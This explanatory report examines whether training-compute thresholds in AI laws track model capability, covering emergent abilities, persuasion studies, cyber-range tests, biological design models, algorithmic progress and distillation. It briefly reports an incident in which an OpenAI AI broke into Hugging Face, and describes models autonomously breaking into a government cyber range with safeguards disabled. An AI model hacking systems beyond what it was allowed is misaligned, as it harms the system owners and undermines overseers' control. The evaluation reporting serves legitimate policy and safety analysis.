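When a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, a model whose accuracy on each part of an answer rises from 50% to 80% hardly seems to improve, while one that goes from 80% to 99% seems to have acquired a new skill. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, its improvement looked much less sudden. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in a large collection of tests occurred under just two scoring rules, one of which was exact matching.

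Coarse scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues trained models of several sizes and recorded their test scores as the loss fell. On some tests, scores stayed at chance until the loss dropped below a certain level, then rose. That level was about the same for large and small models, and the threshold remained under finer scoring. If this is right, loss predicts when an ability will appear better than compute does, though researchers still have to find the critical level for each ability by experiment.

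Scores on multiple-choice tests are also harder to predict from compute because a model picks the right option only if it gives that option a higher probability than each wrong one. More compute reliably raises the probability of the right answer but affects the probabilities of wrong answers less predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues found in a 2024 paper that the relationship between compute and measured performance weakens at each step from raw probabilities to a final score.

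The dispute over whether capabilities jump suddenly as models grow matters to regulators mainly because it affects forecasting. If the jumps come from how tests are scored, careful measurement of small models could give warning of what larger ones will do. If some jumps are real, a compute threshold has to be set well below them. Neither side's evidence shows that dangerous capabilities begin at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

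### All models, or the best models of one year

The correlation between compute and ability depends heavily on which models are in the sample. Suppose scores follow Denain's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, but models typically land 8 points (an invented figure) above or below that trend for other reasons. In a sample whose compute is spread evenly over a ten-thousandfold range, compute explains 75% of the variation in scores. In a sample of leading models from a single year, whose compute differs by at most a factor of four, it explains about 6%. The slope is the same in both samples, but compute varies too little in the second to explain much of the variation in scores.

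Both figures can be useful, depending on what a rule is meant to do. The wide range is relevant to separating frontier models from the thousands of small ones, but a rule that tries to rank this year's leading models by risk relies on the narrow range, where compute would be almost no help.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that higher compute explains 80% to 90% of performance differences at the frontier. They broke down the scores of the top models at the start and end of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By their estimate, the compute behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over that period. This is good evidence that the frontier advanced mostly because companies used more compute, but not that the best of several models released in the same year is the one with the most compute. By their own analysis, GPT-4.5 made rather poor use of its compute for an OpenAI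 model.

Two other OpenAI models differed widely in capability even though they were released within a year of each other. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind staff, compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a version trained to reason at length before it answers. Epoch's best guess is that o1 was built on GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, and o1-high scored 77%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 29-point gain would normally take about 260 times the compute.

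### From general ability to a particular danger

Most abilities rise together, which is why a single index can work. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between its index and the individual tests in it, and the lowest was 0.46. Including a test in the index raises its correlation. Developers can also aim for a particular skill. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis on MATH Level 5, the gap in efficiency between models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

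The current leaders differ in the same way. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. These gaps are small, but they are in commercial skills that every developer tries to improve. Researchers have to establish separately for each dangerous skill how closely it follows general ability.

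### Persuasion

The best-designed evidence concerns political persuasion. SB 53 does not include persuasion among its catastrophic harms, but people could misuse it on a large scale, and researchers can measure it directly by testing whether people change their minds.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) reports an early experiment in which researchers showed American adults short messages on policy issues, written by people or by one of 24 language models, and compared their opinions with those of a control group. Larger models wrote more persuasive messages, but the gains shrank so quickly that the researchers predicted persuasiveness would soon reach a ceiling.

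Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how conversations with AI models change political opinions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, most of which had instructions to persuade them of a given position. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a written message from the same model, and more than a third of one model's immediate effect remained a month later.

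Across models spanning more than four orders of magnitude in compute, a tenfold increase in compute raised the persuasive effect by 1.59 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues then looked only at open models they had given identical post-training, which removes one large source of differences between companies. Among these models, the gain was 1.83 points, with a 95% interval of 1.42 to 2.25, so compute predicts persuasiveness quite reliably when post-training is the same.

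Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The interval includes the overall figure of 1.59, so compute may still matter for these models, but it is a poor way to rank them. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.05), which probably used about five and twelve times as much compute, respectively. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o, presumably with the same pretraining, moved them by 8.62 points. In a direct comparison, the two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, more than the study's trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute.

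Even changing the instructions had a larger effect than a tenfold increase in training compute. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.

The result that most challenges a compute threshold comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues had it generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to choose the one most likely to persuade. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took perhaps fifty times as much compute to train. But the second model was a modified GPT-4o, which weakens the evidence that someone could get the same result with little compute.

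### Hacking

Tests of hacking ability come closer to the harms legislators have in mind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. The hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls. AISI planted a weak path for models to find in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

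The outcome, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), could hardly be more lopsided. Both of the newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
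| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The models still had to find their own way in, which they did by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools.

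None of this shows whether training compute predicted the result. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) summarizes the test but doesn't give training compute for any of the three models. GPT-6 Astra may well have been trained with more compute than GPT-5.6 Sol, but without the figures, nobody outside the company can say how much more, or separate the effect of the extra compute from that of better training methods.

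Comparing the two models' general ability would not have given much warning. Epoch AI puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on its capabilities index and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. It found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, so the four-point gap is roughly three and a half months of progress. Yet one model succeeded every time and the other never did. Part of this contrast probably comes from the scoring, since a break-in needs a long series of steps and one failure can end the attempt, much like the ten-token answer above. Even so, a small and fairly predictable gain in general ability can take a model from never completing an attack to always completing it.

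Hacking ability also rises somewhat independently of general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI found it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Those two models came out only two months apart, so GLM-5.2's general ability was still a decent guide to its hacking ability.

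GLM-5.3 is harder to reconcile with a threshold based on pretraining compute than its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai titled its announcement "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities" and attributed every gain to post-training on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 first among downloadable models for cyber capability that October. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, which would have been identical for both models. Even a count that included post-training might have risen only a little.

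### Biology

Some of the models that matter most in biology are specialized. EvolutionaryScale trained the largest version of ESM3, which generates proteins, with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is roughly a language model for DNA. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual formula. Llama 3.1 405B used about 17 times as much training compute as Evo 2, and GPT-4.5 perhaps a hundred times as much.

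These models can do things that a model with more general knowledge can't necessarily do. ESM3's developers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues fine-tuned small versions of Evo, with 7 billion parameters and no more than about 10^23 FLOP of pretraining, on a family of viruses that infect bacteria. They used the models to generate complete new genomes and built the most promising in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses.

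A general capabilities index would miss this just as a compute threshold does, because a model that generates DNA sequences cannot answer test questions in English. *Frontier AI Auditing* likewise notes that systems trained on particular kinds of data may be dangerous in one area despite scoring poorly on general tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the vast differences in compute between types of model as one known defect of compute thresholds. Evo 2 and ESM3 were both trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Of the rules discussed so far, only the 2023 executive order, since revoked, had a threshold low enough to cover them.

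The viruses that King and colleagues made cannot infect people, and making them took an expert laboratory, so the work does not show that anyone with a small model can make a pandemic. The developers of Evo 2 also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this kind of filtering works on open protein models, but that fine-tuning on the missing data may undo its effect.

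Specialized models mostly extend what experts can do, while the fear about general models is that they could coach non-experts. Evo 2 is no evidence about whether that second danger grows with compute. The two kinds of model may also become harder to separate. AISI has tested whether leading coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can do so reliably, a general model trained with a lot of compute could give its user a specialized model that takes little compute to train.

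### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. Better data, better training methods and extra computation when a model runs can all substitute for training compute. Researchers also have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. Hooker notes that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations over any other number.

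Much of Hooker's evidence consists of small models that outperform large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best model under that size. Falcon 180B, for example, scored lower than Llama 3 8B, which has less than 5% as many parameters.

Comparing the two models by parameter count exaggerates the gap in their training compute. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, which gives about 7 × 10^23 and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model still clearly won with about a fifth of the compute, and that difference is well within the spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues later measured. But both models are below every general threshold in the table of laws above, so the example shows that compute is a poor way to rank mid-sized models and has little bearing on whether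 the most dangerous models are above those thresholds.

Hooker also cites evidence that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorize more private data, so for these harms risk does rise with compute. This increase occurs at scales far below 10^25, which is an argument against where the thresholds are set more than against compute as a measure. Hooker infers that governments chose high thresholds because they expected future models to bring new dangers, and asks them to say which ones.

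Heim and Koessler reply that compute only has to serve as a first filter. A first filter does not need to rank the models it catches. If the ten most capable models of a year all exceed 10^26 FLOP, a threshold at that level catches all ten, even if the best of them used the least compute. Epoch AI, which is otherwise critical of compute metrics, accepts this part of the argument and expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing first where companies use the most compute.

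The findings on GPT-4o's persuasiveness, the 41-fold spread in efficiency and the weak correlation within a single year support Hooker's criticism of compute as a measure of risk, but they do little to weaken the case for using it as a filter. The growth in compute behind the best models and the steady rise in persuasiveness across four orders of magnitude both support the filter, because a company that wants the most capable model still has good reason to use a lot of compute.

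A compute threshold would be less useful as a filter if a dangerous model fell below it, and the closest examples are in biology. Other regulation can reasonably cover a recognizable category such as DNA models, but not a general model that turns out to be unusually good at hacking. The place to look for such a general model is among downloadable models. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The threshold would catch them too if they were trained with similar compute. But if they needed much less, as better algorithms would allow, a threshold that caught the first model with a dangerous ability could miss the next one within months.

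## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. They change the architecture, choose better training data, or divide the same compute more effectively between parameters and data, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla. These changes raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. As efficiency rises, reaching a fixed capability takes less compute, but a legal threshold set as a number of operations stays the same.

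If the improvement is steady, a halving formula describes it:

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

C0 is the compute a capability needs at the start, C(t) is the compute it needs t months later, and h is the halving time, the number of months it takes the requirement to halve.

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. If the halving time h is 8 months, the compute the capability needs halves 4.5 times in 36 months, to about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than half the European threshold. If h is 16 months, the requirement halves 2.25 times, to about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the European threshold but only a fifth of the Californian one. So h determines whether European law would still presume, after 36 months, that a model with this capability poses a systemic risk.

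Researchers also express the same gain as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, using algorithms three times as efficient as those of the reference date, has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the 3 × 10^25 FLOP counts toward the thresholds in the laws.

### Estimating the halving time

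The usual baseline for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It uses more than 200 measurements of how well models published between 2012 and 2023 predicted text in WikiText or Penn Treebank. Researchers have used these two datasets for many years, so old and new models can be compared.

The analysis adds the date to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. It treats each year of algorithmic progress as if it had multiplied the number of parameters and the number of training tokens by fixed factors, and it estimates those factors by fitting the equation to the data. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, multiplying the two factors gives the yearly growth in effective compute. For example, if progress doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective number of tokens every 16 months (invented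 figures), effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over 36 months, a requirement of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 6.8 × 10^23 if the halving time were 5 months and to 1.7 × 10^25 if it were 14, a 25-fold difference. The estimate leaves out gains from fine-tuning or from letting a model reason at length. The study also found that growth in compute contributed more to the models' overall improvement than better algorithms did.

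Most other estimates show slower progress. In a 2020 study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a leading 2012 model fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 15 months. For language models, Whitfill argued in 2025 that the larger models in such data also tend to look more efficient, and that correcting for this might cut the estimated total gain by a factor of ten. The reduced gain, spread over eleven years, would mean a halving time of about a year.

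### Gains that grow with scale

The halving formula assumes that a better algorithm saves every developer the same proportion of compute. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their equation and chose one that makes this assumption. It predicted results not used to fit it slightly better than versions in which the benefit of scale could change, but the difference was too small to show clearly whether the assumption is right.

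In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) experimented with a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. They varied one component at a time, such as the optimizer or the way the model represents word order, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

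Even with generous estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total efficiency gain at this small scale was about 76-fold, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of around 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size, the Transformer's advantage kept growing. Extrapolating to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute between parameters and data as Chinchilla did contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted about 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, so the compute needed halved roughly every 11 months. The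 largest Transformer they trained had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long, and a small error in the slope would change the result a lot.

If they are right, small developers have gained much less than the average gain. They estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to a decade of better chips. A technique that helps only at large scale is also hard for a small developer to discover, because it shows little benefit in a small experiment.

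This is less reassuring for a compute threshold than it sounds. A training run of 10^16 FLOP is a billionth of the size that triggers the European rules. A company training at 10^24 FLOP is small only compared with the leaders, and it uses Transformers as they do. The later changes to the Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped larger and smaller models about equally. Their results are therefore good evidence that a hobbyist cannot count on the average rate of progress, but weak evidence that the same is true of a company with a hundredth of the leader's compute.

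The benefits of newer techniques may depend more on scale. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for a mixture-of-experts design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A company that copied such a design would get most of the benefit at 10^24 and hardly any at 10^20.

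Scale also makes the halving time depend on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A regulator who wants to know how soon other companies could match a 2026 model needs a rate measured from the algorithms of 2026. An average that begins in 2012 is a poor substitute because much of the gain it measures comes from an architectural change that everyone has already made.

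### Progress since 2023

Neither study includes algorithms introduced after 2023. Later evidence suggests faster progress but does not provide a reliable halving time. OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

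That doesn't mean the halving time has become seven times shorter, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute, and training on more code would lower it on this particular sample. Separating these causes would require knowing how much compute went into each model. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) nevertheless thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

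Companies with good records of their own training runs could measure the rate directly, but the result could depend on the method. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, the company can report a gain of a little over threefold. But if it uses the 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might match it with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a gain of 2.5-fold.

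A threshold requires another comparison, between the compute used for the 2025 model and the compute that the 2026 algorithms need to match it. If the gain keeps shrinking with scale at the same rate, Davidson's example implies that the 2026 algorithms need about half as much. The same year of research then gives a halving time of 7 months by the measure a company would most naturally use, and 11 or 12 months for a competitor trying to match last year's model. Davidson has heard rumors of tenfold gains a year and suspects that companies calculate them using the measure that gives the larger gain.

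The table applies the formula to each of these rates, starting from 10^26 FLOP.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Compute needed after 36 months | Time to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumored tenfold yearly gain (Davidson) | 3.6 months | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of interval | 5 months | 6.8 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
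| Gundlach and colleagues | 11 months | 1.1 × 10^25 | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of interval | 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress could also change as AI systems take over more of the research. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow this progress, because so many past gains depended on larger training runs. Davidson agrees that limits would slow it but thinks the effect is small, since companies probably measure their progress over months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. The disagreement matters for predicting how much a cap on the size of training runs would also slow algorithmic progress.

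### More companies catch up, and the leaders move ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name two effects of more efficient training methods. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every actor gets more capability from the compute it has, so the largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first.

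Suppose a leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^24. Both use the best algorithms, and improvements in those algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 8 months. After 27 months, efficiency has risen tenfold, so the follower can build a model that would once have taken 10^25 FLOP, and the leader can build one that would have taken 10^27. After 53 months, the follower can match the leader's original model, but the leader can now build one that would once have taken 10^28. If both keep the same compute budgets and algorithms keep improving at this rate, the follower reaches each capability about 53 months after the leader.

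If both companies also increase their compute fourfold each year, the follower needs only about 23 months to match the leader's original model. The leader keeps its hundredfold advantage in compute.

Companies don't all have the best algorithms. A leader can extend its lead by keeping its methods secret, while a follower with unusually good methods can catch up sooner. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found equals more than three years of progress at a halving time of 8 months, so a skilled follower might not have to wait at all. Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, or make up for a weaker model by using more compute when they run it.

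### How soon a threshold misses the models that follow

The access effect is the reason why a fixed threshold can catch the first model with a dangerous capability and miss later ones that are just as dangerous. How long this takes depends on how far above the threshold the first model was. If a model trained with C0 FLOP is the first to have some capability, and the threshold is T, an equally capable model can fall below the threshold after

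t = h × log2(C0 / T)

For the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, this gives:

| Compute of the first model | Halving time of 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 months | 1.1 months | 2.2 months |
| 3 × 10^26 | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| 10^27 | 13 months | 27 months | 53 months |

When a model only just crosses the threshold, another developer could match it within weeks or months using slightly less compute, and would have none of the duties the threshold triggers. Matching a model trained with ten times the threshold while staying below it would take a year or more, even if algorithms improve quickly, which gives regulators more time.

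The same arithmetic helps explain how fast downloadable models catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed frontier models in hacking. At a halving time of 8 months, better algorithms would cut the compute needed by only 29% to 45% over that period. If either model's developer used a small fraction of the leaders' compute, general algorithmic progress at the historical rate wouldn't explain how the model caught up so quickly. Distillation or unusually good engineering would be more likely reasons.

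A threshold's failure to catch later models matters more for some dangers than for others. If a company reports that its model can break into a certain kind of network, operators can repair those networks before weaker developers get the same ability. Early warning helps less when a model offers expert help with a biological weapon, because defenses could take years to build and every additional developer makes a leak or a careless release more likely. Pilz, Heim and Brown think governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available, by building defenses or trying to limit the spread of those capabilities. A threshold that gives 27 months of warning is useful for either approach if someone acts in that time.

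### Growing budgets bring in more models

While better algorithms let capable models slip under a fixed threshold, growing budgets push more and more models over it. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Epoch AI's estimates in April 2025 put about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

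| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | End of 2028, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

To get these figures, Kumar and Manning assumed that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went into models that each used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. Under these assumptions, more new models cross the threshold each year than the year before.

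The forecasts count a slightly different set of models from the one the laws will cover. They include some Chinese models that will never go on sale in Europe or America, and some image and video generators that the EU's rules for general-purpose models may not cover. But they leave out modified versions of existing models, and they draw on a database of notable models that misses many lesser-known ones. Kumar and Manning think this gap in the database makes their median too low, if anything.

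They also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, a steady number that a regulator could plan for. But the threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew, so models with a given capability would escape regulation even sooner than under a fixed threshold.

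As training budgets grow, more models cross a fixed compute threshold, which certainly adds to the regulator's workload. Whether the extra models are false positives depends on what the threshold is for. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was dangerous in 2025, one trained with the same compute and better algorithms in 2028 is probably at least as capable, and the growth in budgets does not make it safe. The later model is a false positive only if the world has adapted in the meantime or the 2025 model was never dangerous.

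The two ways of thinking about danger require opposite changes to the threshold. To keep catching models with a particular capability, a regulator should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. With a halving time of 8 months, it would fall from 10^26 to about 4 × 10^24 after three years. A regulator who wants to watch only the leaders should instead raise it as budgets grow, to about 7 × 10^27 after three years if growth is 4.1-fold a year. The two thresholds would then differ by more than a thousandfold, and keeping the threshold at 10^26 would serve neither purpose well.

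### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

All these calculations assume that the most capable models are above the threshold at least when they first appear. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave reason to doubt that on December 4, 2026, when he said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute it takes to train Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, and that some used far less.

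McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. Companies usually keep their compute figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one hurts Anthropic competitively. Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, its figures are a poor guide to how much compute other companies use.

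The statement doesn't give the total for each model. "Most" could mean six out of ten models or nine out of ten, and the exceptions could be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the models below that level include several versions of Opus. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Ryan Greenblatt's speculation, based on Anthropic's total compute, that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. If so, Anthropic's most powerful models are still well above the American thresholds.

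McCandlish also did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. backslashN reports a later clarification that the figure includes post-training, which rules out the most obvious way it could have been misleading. It is still unclear whether the figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts if the data is not public. If a smaller Claude model learned from the outputs of a larger one, its own total could be modest even though it depended on a much larger training run.

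On the same day, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Outsiders could estimate how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving if they also knew how much compute was used to train each of those models, but an upper limit on compute that applies to most models is not enough to make that estimate.

The disclosure also casts doubt on outsiders' counts of models above 10^26 FLOP. When developers publish nothing, analysts often have to rely on estimates. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP but, after reading the statement, considered a figure four times lower. An error of that size matters little for a long-run trend, but it can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26 may also be too high if other developers do as Anthropic does and spend their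 growing budgets on experiments and running their models, while keeping most training runs below that level.

Defenders of compute thresholds have relied on the claim that new dangers appear first in the models that use the most compute. A strong version of this claim is that every model that advances the frontier uses more than 10^26 FLOP. McCandlish's statement contradicts that version, since at least one leading developer has released several models that advanced the frontier without exceeding that threshold. But a model can advance the frontier by doing office work better or more cheaply, and neither is a new danger of the kind these laws address. The statement doesn't show that the first model with a particular dangerous capability was below the threshold. If Mythos did use 10^27 FLOP and was the first to have that capability, the original claim has not yet been refuted.

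The claim now holds by a smaller margin, though. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 tripled effective compute. If an earlier Fable model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company with those methods could match it with 10^26, right at the American threshold. The claim would then depend on companies choosing to train their most capable models with far more compute than the threshold, a business decision that can change from year to year.

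McCandlish concludes that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone can miss capable models, and Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold since June. McCandlish also blames reliance on the 10^26 FLOP threshold for regulation's failure to cover an incident in which OpenAI's AI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the hack. McCandlish's explanation of why it did not apply is harder to check, because Anthropic says it cannot see other developers' training figures.

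If Anthropic counts compute the way California's SB 53 does, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models under that law, however capable they are. European law probably covers more of them, since its threshold is 10^25 and California's is 10^26. Anthropic's notifications to the European Commission may already contain the totals that McCandlish left out.

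## Capability gained through distillation, post-training and inference

Any company with access to a strong model can use distillation, which may explain some of Claude's low training compute totals. A developer can also improve a pretrained model greatly with a little reinforcement learning, and a user can get more out of the improved model by letting it run for longer. These methods all widen the gap between the training compute counted under a law and what the model can do.

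### How distillation works

The developer of a weaker model (the student) collects a large set of questions or tasks. A stronger model (the teacher) answers them, usually writing out its reasoning. The developer throws away answers that are wrong or badly written and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Fine-tuning trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as pretraining did with web pages, until it tends to reason and answer like the teacher.

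Distillation saves compute because the teacher has already found the solutions. In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a correct solution by itself, and it typically gets one grade per attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long. If it never solves a type of problem, it learns almost nothing from trying. A teacher's worked solution gives it something to learn from at every token, even on problems it could not have solved alone.

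Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models for customers. It also describes a variant in which a rival had Claude grade answers against a rubric. A student model can then learn from Claude's grades through reinforcement learning, without copying its text.

### Two experiments from early 2025

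*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trained one copy by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over 5 million attempts at problems in mathematics, programming and science. It fine-tuned the other copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1, its own reasoning model, and gave that copy no reinforcement learning.

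| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled copy scored higher than the copy trained with reinforcement learning on every test, with the largest gaps on the two tests where the reinforcement learning copy was weakest. This is a single comparison, and a better reinforcement learning method might have narrowed the gap. The distilled copy also scored below its teacher on every test.

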